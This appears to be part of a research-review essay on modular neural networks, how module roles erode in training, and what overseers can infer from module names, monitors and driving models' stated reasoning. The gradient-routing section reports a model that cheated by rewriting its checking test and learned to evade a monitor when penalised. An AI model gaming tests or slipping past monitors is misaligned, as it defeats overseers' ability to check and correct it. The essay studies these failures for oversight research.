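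Which resource limit matters depends on the design. In Béna and Goodman (2025), *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, the number of connections mattered most when each module received one digit. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both. Modules with separate outputs often divided the work differently, with one making the decisions and the other supplying context. The networks were tiny, so the thresholds won't carry over to larger systems, but the results show that a modular design doesn't guarantee the intended roles.

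Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied tasks where the right division of labour is known. Each task had 2 to 32 rules, and each example came with a label identifying the rule that applied. A rule might be y = αx₁ + βx₂, with its own values of α and β. The networks had one module per rule and had to learn which module to use for each example. For comparison, an oracle version sent each example to the module for its rule.

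Across about 20,000 trained models, the oracle version usually performed best, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks only slightly outperformed a single large network. They often left some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this problem grew worse as the number of rules increased.

The modular networks could have represented the oracle's solution, and every training step used fresh data. Modules in their intended roles would have scored better on these tasks, but training didn't produce those roles. The researchers didn't tune the training settings for each model, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

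### Separate objectives and frozen modules

Instead of hoping that the final score will produce the right roles, a designer can give each module its own objective. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, recommend a separate loss for each part of a world model, chosen to suit the available labels. If the true positions of an object are known, training can compare the model's positions with them directly. If only rough ranges are known, it can also penalise jerky movement:

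loss = Σ (pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂)²

Positions of 0, 1 and 2 have no penalty because the speed is constant, while positions of 0, 2 and 2 have a penalty of 4 because the speed drops from 2 to 0. Smooth positions can still be wrong, so the penalty is a weaker constraint than true labels.

In the earlier particle-filter experiments, joint training gave lower errors than individual training, which is consistent with the common objection that separately trained modules can't adapt to each other. *Denoising Particle Filters* (Röstel and Bäuml, 2026) reports a different result for a filter whose parts are never trained together.

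The motion model learns to predict a robot's next state from its current state and command, one step at a time. The measurement model learns to predict the random noise added to a true state, given the noisy state and the sensor readings. When the filter runs, the motion model moves each point in the cloud of possible states. The filter then adds some noise to each point and removes it in small steps. Each step pulls the point towards states that fit the sensor readings and towards the motion model's prediction.

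The table shows how poorly each method's estimates fit the true states in simulation, so lower is better. In the last column, camera images were available for only 2% of time steps, compared with 20% in training.

| Method | Training | Spinning object | Robot hand | Pushing objects | Pushing, fewer images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising particle filter | Separate | −1.1 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
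| Differentiable particle filter | Joint | 0.2 | 17.7 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| Newer differentiable filter | Joint | −0.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Recurrent network | Joint | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Transformer | Joint | −0.3 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 9.0 |

The separately trained filter matched or beat every jointly trained method, even though those methods were trained directly on the measure in the table. Adding another position sensor without retraining also improved the filter's estimates of both position and orientation.

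But it combines separate training with a new algorithm, and Röstel and Bäuml didn't train the same algorithm jointly, so we can't tell how much separate training contributed. They also tuned a few of the filter's settings for the best final score, and kept a known bias towards familiar states because it made the filter more stable. So the system still compensates for its own flaws, but in a few visible settings instead of inside the motion model.

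Freezing is another way to keep a module from changing while other modules train. *BRICKS-WM* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) splits a world model into one module for the agent's body and one for its surroundings. The surroundings module receives only a learned signal from the agent's side, never the agent's state or action directly, so a designer can freeze it and train a new agent module to work with it. Trained from scratch, the split model controlled simulated robots about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Reusing the frozen module also gave competitive results, especially when the new task was related to the old one.

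This design sends no signal from the surroundings back to the agent, so it may do worse where objects push back. The new agent module must send signals like those the frozen module received in training. Freezing a module also doesn't stop other modules from ignoring it, as Cao and colleagues' reader ignored its retriever.

### What can pass through a narrow interface?

In BRICKS-WM, the surroundings module doesn't receive the agent's action directly. It receives a list of numbers computed from the action and the agent's next state. Withholding the action itself doesn't prevent these numbers from carrying information about both.

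An interface with few connections can still carry a lot of information. In the two-digit network, one module only needs to tell the other whether a digit is odd or even. But a single connection carries a number, so it could identify the digit itself by using the values 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. Sparse connections probably encourage specialisation because such a code is hard to learn.

Rounding a signal to yes or no, as with concept scores, limits it to one bit, but ten such signals can still distinguish 1,024 cases. Written text can carry far more information, and Cao and colleagues' question splitter passed on answers through it. A strict template that allowed only numbered references to earlier answers would have blocked some of this, but it would also have ruled out some legitimate questions.

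Restricting a module's training data doesn't reliably limit what information it passes on either. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of only five of the ten digits. Its codes still contained enough information to reconstruct the other five well. To find out what an interface carries, a designer has to test it, for example by training a separate decoder on its signals.

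### Training a network to pass swap tests

Interchange intervention training uses swap tests as a training objective. The designer first writes a causal model, which is a small program whose intermediate variables have known meanings, and picks a part of the network to represent each variable. In the version by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, training then repeats four steps:

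1. Run the network on one input and record the state of the chosen part.
2. Run the network on a second input, but replace that part's state with the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the program and take its output as the correct answer.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to that answer.

Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if two inputs, a and b, are both 1. It computes

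h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. The designer wants h₁ to represent a and h₂ to represent b. The network gets all four possible inputs right. But suppose we take h₁ from the input (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and put it into the run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5. The sum is 0.95, so the network answers "false". The program now has a = 1 and b = 1, so it answers "true". The network failed 6 of the 32 possible swaps, and a single training step fixed them all.

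If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, swapping that part always has the effect that the program predicts, but the part can still contain other information. After the training step, h₁ still includes 0.05b. This is too little to change the answer here, but another module could learn to use it.

In the main test, the network's input was four handwritten digits arranged in a square, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it should output. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training but did in the test. The last two columns show how often the network gave the right output after a swap.

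| Training | Test accuracy | Swaps, training data | Swaps, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| With labels for all four digits | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| With extra examples made by swapping pictures | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, within the same position | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, between any positions | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange between any positions, with labels | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

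Here a constraint on the network's parts turned complete failure into good performance. But the network trained on swaps within the same position still failed on new combinations, even though it passed nearly every swap test on training data, so its parts performed their roles only on familiar inputs. Swaps between positions give each position digits that it otherwise lacks. Swapping the pictures themselves does much the same and worked almost as well, so most of the gain may come from more varied training.

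Varied training can also correct a network's answers without making its parts work as intended. On a task about how two sentences relate, a network trained with extra examples answered perfectly but failed most swap tests. With interchange training, it scored nearly 100% on both the task and the swap tests. Interchange training helped less on a harder task, turning commands into actions. When the correct action sequence was longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 5.7% to only 25.8%, even with labels added.

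To use the method, someone must know the right program and match its variables to parts of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) points out that different matches can give different results. In the test with four digits, matching the variables to layers near the output didn't work. In a system with named modules, the names already suggest the match, but writing the program may be hard. For a world model, the program would be a simulator of the environment.

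### Sending training signals only to chosen parts

Gradient routing doesn't specify what a part should compute. It controls which examples can change the part. For each example, the designer gives the part a mask m, usually 0 or 1, and the network passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

where a is the part's output and sg is the stop-gradient. The result equals a in either case, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. But if m is 0, no gradient flows back through that output. Gradient routing is therefore a stop-gradient that the designer can turn on or off for each example.

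Cloud and colleagues split a 32-number code for pictures of digits into two halves. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the last 16. A penalty on large values encouraged the two halves to specialise. A separate decoder that saw only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every picture of 0 to 4.

They also trained an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost. A supervisor wanted it to reach diamonds but in some episodes couldn't see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell which squares were supervised. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts only when supervised. With routing, each supervised episode trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, while unsupervised episodes trained the whole network normally. Using the diamond module alone, the agent did about as well with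 5% supervision as agents trained by other methods did with 30%.

Some knowledge may still end up in the wrong part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this with a more direct version that blocks updates to the parameters themselves. They trained a language model on English and Spanish stories, let the labelled Spanish text update only a small part of the model, and then deleted that part. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled and could update the whole model. The remaining model predicted Spanish only as well as one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

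They suggest that the unlabelled text mostly strengthened the part that had already begun to learn Spanish. The share that leaked fell as the models grew, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, isolating biology in the same way increased the computing needed to reach the same performance on other topics by about 5%. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) combines routing with freezing, so only certain modules and the routers that choose between them can learn. The routers are not isolated, because they still learn from both kinds of data.

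Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried routing on an 8-billion-parameter model. They froze the model and added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete after training. The model solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor detected only the crudest kind of cheating. Attempts it flagged trained only the disposable neurons, and all others trained both sets. The model also practised on separate coding problems with the disposable neurons switched off.

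When the researchers instead penalised flagged attempts, the model learned to cheat on about 26% of the puzzles in a way the monitor missed. With routing, deleting the disposable neurons reduced cheating to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

The undetected kinds of cheating never became common in that run, possibly because the crude kind already earned the full reward, so this result doesn't show that routing would have contained them. Ward and colleagues report that routing often gives worse results on the intended task than a penalty does, perhaps because deleting the disposable neurons also removes useful skills. Leaving out the practice with those neurons removed reduced performance to near zero in two of six toy environments and below the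 untrained model's level in another.

Controlling which examples update a part doesn't determine how other parts use its output, and none of these experiments used a pipeline such as a retriever and a reader. But a designer could try routing on Cao and colleagues' question splitter. Attempts in which a sub-question contains an answer would train only an adapter that the designer would delete after training. This would require a detector for such answers, but it wouldn't have to catch them all.

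### When is a constraint worth its cost?

Constraints improved performance when the intended division of labour suited the task but training didn't produce it, as with Mittal and colleagues' oracle modules or the lazy reasoning agent. They reduced performance the most when the system could score higher by breaking that division, as the question splitter did.

The table lists each remedy's requirements and effects. The results come from different tasks, so they don't show which remedy is cheapest overall.

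| Remedy | What it needs | What it guarantees | Measured cost or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few connections between modules | A task that divides cleanly | Nothing about roles | Accuracy fell with fewer connections in Béna and Goodman's task |
| Separate objectives | A suitable target for each module | One module's loss can't change another module | Matched or beat joint training in Röstel and Bäuml's simulations |
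| Freezing | A module that already does its job | Its own computation stays the same | Competitive control with new agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
| Yes-or-no signals | Concepts that cover what the task needs | At most one bit per signal | Lower accuracy, especially if concepts are missing |
| Labels for module outputs | Correct outputs for some examples | Nothing on unfamiliar inputs | Answer score rose from 65.3 to 65.7 in Subramanian and colleagues' text task |
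| Interchange intervention training | A causal model and a match to the network's parts | At zero loss, swaps have the predicted effects | Test accuracy rose from 0% to 94% in Geiger and colleagues' digit task, but each update needs two runs |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some examples, even imperfect ones | With parameter masks, labelled examples can't update protected parts | About 5% more computing in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test |
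| Role Anchor | A trusted starting point and a role prompt | Nothing strict, since it is only a penalty | Accuracy 7 to 25 points lower |

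## What can an overseer conclude from a module's name?

An AI system's overseers, such as a regulator or a company's safety team, can't follow every computation in it, so a design with named modules looks attractive. If one module predicts what will happen and another scores how desirable that is, an overseer could read the predictions to see where a plan leads and the scores to see what the system optimises for. The overseer could then spot a dangerous plan before the system carried it out.

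### LeCun's six modules

The best-known design of this kind is the six-module agent that Yann LeCun proposed in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the states they would lead to, and a cost module assigns each predicted state a numerical cost. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

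The cost module has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, by hand to represent basic drives such as avoiding damage, and training never changes it. The second, a critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost's future values. The fixed intrinsic cost makes the agent's goals easy to locate, but they may still be the wrong goals. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make such an agent controllable and kind.

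Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module can pass gradients to the modules before it. But gradients can pass through a world model without changing it, as in the first Dreamer agent, so this doesn't establish whether the modules would train together.

### Will a world model stay a world model?

LeCun's paper led to a debate on the online forum LessWrong. Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) argued that the design would make an agent much easier to interpret. If people could decode the world model's states, they could check every plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent acted. But Vendrov also asked how separate the modules would stay. With end-to-end training, the world model might start to learn a policy. For example, it could in effect determine the agent's action by wrongly predicting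 disaster after every other action.

A commenter called Algon doubted that the design was any easier to interpret than other neural networks, since it would still consist of numbers that training had produced. Someone, apparently Vendrov, replied that explicit planning at least gives a clear reason for each action, namely that the model predicted a low-cost result. They added that this holds only if the separation between model and actor survives training, which LeCun assumes but doesn't defend.

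Byrnes was moderately optimistic that a world model and a value function could each do only its intended job, because designers can tailor each one narrowly to that job. Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) gives more detailed reasons. A model that learns by guessing things that have already happened, such as the next word of an old text, can't improve its score by influencing them. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, also follows only the algorithm's intended operations, so if the model happened to tamper with its training signal, the gradient wouldn't systematically reinforce the tampering.

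These positions are compatible. Byrnes assumes a world model that trains only on prediction error, while Vendrov worries mainly about end-to-end training. Vendrov at first described LeCun's design as end-to-end, then withdrew this when a commenter pointed out that the paper doesn't say so. But Vendrov still expected some joint training, because the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules.

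Byrnes's optimism also concerns a narrower question than an overseer usually has. The argument is that a predictor won't start pursuing goals, but its predictions could still be inaccurate. DreamerV3's world model received no gradient from the actor and was still a poor simulator for unfamiliar policies. Byrnes adds that even proving the world model safe would be only a tiny step towards showing that the whole agent is safe.

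### Supervising the process or the outcome

In *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research lab Ought make a broader case for training each part on its own job. They distinguish supervising outcomes, where a system is optimised for its final results, from supervising the process, where each step is judged on whether it is the right thing to do. For example, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them could look for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these steps without knowing the final answer.

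They see two advantages in process supervision. It works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts decades ahead, and it gives a system no final score to game. MuZero is their example of the alternative, because its "world model" only has to be useful to the other networks.

They admit that developers have a strong incentive to use outcome supervision. Taking parts that start out meaningful and training them all on one overall measure almost always improves that measure, but it "messes with the meaning of the components". They suggest that a process-based system could include an evaluator that rejects any change that would make a component's role less clear.

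In the comments on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the forum version of the essay, someone named Ivan, probably Vendrov again, asked why people maintaining a system would add such a rule when they are under pressure to improve the final results. Accuracy fell by 25 points when Cao and colleagues' question splitter was held to its role, which gives an idea of how strong that pressure can be. Another comment questioned whether complex process-based systems are easier to understand at all. A network's behaviour may be easier to predict, given the outcome it was optimised for, than that of a program with thousands of lines.

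*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023) objects that the term "process-based" mixes up the plan to reward written steps that look sensible to an auditor with the hope that those steps are the only process going on. The same objection applies to module names. It is aimed at the original pitch for process-based supervision, though most of the essay concerns Holden Karnofsky's different version. Byrnes also expects process supervision to make very advanced systems much less capable, though today's systems may lose nothing.

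### Readable outputs in a driverless car

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless-taxi model whose components are trained together end to end and exchange learned codes. The model also outputs a list of objects and a map of the road that people can read, and Waymo uses these for safety checks. A separate layer in the car verifies each planned path.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A Waymo vice president told Axios that purely end-to-end systems hadn't met the company's safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo.

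A list of objects can support a safety check even if the driving model doesn't use it. The check can confirm that a path doesn't cross a listed pedestrian as long as the list is accurate, however the model chose the path. The list is less useful for explaining that choice, because the learned codes can carry information that the list lacks. A check that relies on the same perception system as the driving model could miss the same pedestrian, and Waymo's post doesn't say how independent the check is from the model.

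Even the intended meaning of a name varies between systems. Waymo's "Critic" reviews drives and flags poor driving instead of estimating future reward.

### Monitoring for a harm that the reward leaves out

Vendrov's proposed check is hardest to rely on when the harm doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for each parcel it delivers and nothing otherwise. It is considering a route that passes very close to a parked car. The table compares what would happen on that route with what a rival model predicts.

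| | Delivered, car undamaged (worth 10) | Delivered, car scratched (worth 10) | Not delivered (worth 0) | Average value | Chance of a scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 40% | 10% | 9 | 40% |
| Rival model | 90% | 0% | 10% | 9 | 0% |

The two models are value equivalent for this decision, so training on value doesn't favor the accurate one. But a monitor that blocks any plan with more than a 5% predicted chance of damage would stop the robot under the accurate model and let it proceed under the rival. The predicted chance of a scratch could be anything from 0% to 90% without changing the value, so a prediction of damage could be just as wrong as a prediction of no damage.

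An auxiliary loss for predicting scratches could fix this particular error, but someone would have to think of the harm in advance and label examples of it. A model trained to predict images is more likely to represent scratches, but it may still miss them because a scratch, like the ball in Pong, covers few pixels and so adds little to the loss.

A prediction of no harm is less informative the more often the model misses real harms. Suppose that 10% of plans would cause damage and the model never raises a false alarm. If it misses 95% of the harmful plans, a prediction of no harm lowers the chance of damage only from 10% to 9.5%. If it misses half, the chance falls to 5.3%, and if it misses 5%, to about 0.6%. An overseer therefore has to measure the miss rate on plans that are known to cause the harm.

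Even a low miss rate can mislead an overseer if the planner searches many plans. If 100 of 1,000 candidate plans would cause damage, a monitor that misses 5% of those lets five through, along with the 900 safe ones. If squeezing past cars saves time, those five may well have the highest predicted reward, in which case the planner will pick one of them.

Acting on the predictions can also distort them. Byrnes imagines people who secretly watch a model's stock forecasts and buy whenever it predicts a rise. Their buying pushes prices up, so the model is rarely wrong when it predicts a rise but often wrong when it predicts a fall, and it gradually stops predicting falls. A safety monitor could have a similar effect if it stops a robot whenever the world model predicts a collision. No collision follows, so a model that keeps learning without information about the stops may learn to predict that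 these situations are safe. One of Byrnes's remedies is to give the model information about the intervention, so that it can learn why the predicted event didn't happen.

### Matching claims to tests

Many newer driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. A model might write, for example, that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text causes the action in four models. They edited the reasoning while keeping the camera images the same, for instance by negating the decision or replacing it with one from another scene.

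A model may react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

effect of meaning = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the distance between the trajectories the model produces from the two texts. If a negated decision moves the trajectory by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres comes from the meaning. In the tests, changing the text's meaning had much less effect than blanking the cameras.

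Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so a comparatively small effect isn't necessarily zero. The edited text may also contradict what the cameras show, and a car should brake for a visible pedestrian even if the text reads "the path is clear". But in that case the text doesn't control the car, and an overseer can't rely on it to explain the braking. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) gives a more worrying example, in which cars were waiting at a red light. When the text describing the car's past motion was altered, the models still generated the correct explanation that the car had to wait, but their plans had it moving.

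Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, then let the model write new reasoning and plan again. This tests a different claim, that the stated cause affects the car's behaviour. It also helps to remove irrelevant objects, because a model that reacts to every change would otherwise pass. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) labels objects by their effect on the car. At a green light, for example, the light affects the car, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would affect it by stepping out, and a car parked on the shoulder has no effect.

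They also asked 13 models questions about such causes. How well a model answered didn't correlate with how well its trajectories adapted to hypothetical changes in the scene. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result doesn't support judging a model's driving by its answers.

The table matches common claims to the tests they need.

| Claim | Evidence that isn't enough | Test |
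|---|---|---|
| The plan causes the action | The plan sounds sensible and matches the action | Change the plan's meaning, with a paraphrase as a control |
| The reader uses the evidence | The answers are correct | Change the evidence so that the right answer changes |
| The world model would reveal a particular harm | Accurate values, or a clean prediction | Compare its predictions with real outcomes in cases where the harm occurs |
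| The critic estimates value | It fits its own training targets | Compare its estimates with real returns |
| The module has lost its role | The finished module fails a test | Run the same test on saved copies from earlier in training |

A probe can help to find the information that a test should change, but it can't replace the test.

### When does a test expire?

A test result applies to the version that the overseer tested. Waymo keeps retraining its driving model on new experience, and any update could change how the parts work together. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the share of sub-questions that gave away an answer tripled in one round of training, so even a recent test can be out of date. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes than general-purpose models built on the same language models. A model may therefore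 lose skills it already had when it is trained to drive.

The choice of test inputs also matters. If a reader follows all of 100 edited passages, it could still fail on up to about 3% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level, and the result gives no limit for other kinds of passages. Tests should therefore include rare situations and the actions that a different planner might choose. The University of York similarly distinguishes, in safety assurance, between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Developers should also keep some tests out of training, since a module can learn to pass a familiar test without doing its job elsewhere.

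### What a name still tells an overseer

An overseer can infer from a module's name what its designer intended, and so which claims to test first. The wiring and the training procedure are more informative. A module that receives no camera images, directly or through other modules, can't react to a pedestrian that only the cameras detect. If a module is trained only on its own loss, training can't adjust it to suit the other modules, though they can still adjust to it.

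A module's name is also more likely to remain accurate if the module has to work unchanged with many different partners. For example, a vision network that serves many action networks without being changed for any of them can't develop a private code with just one. Ivan doubted that maintainers would protect roles for safety's sake, but thought they might do so to save money. A company that builds robot arms could train one network to turn images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network that uses the same description of objects. The second option may be much cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training each network.
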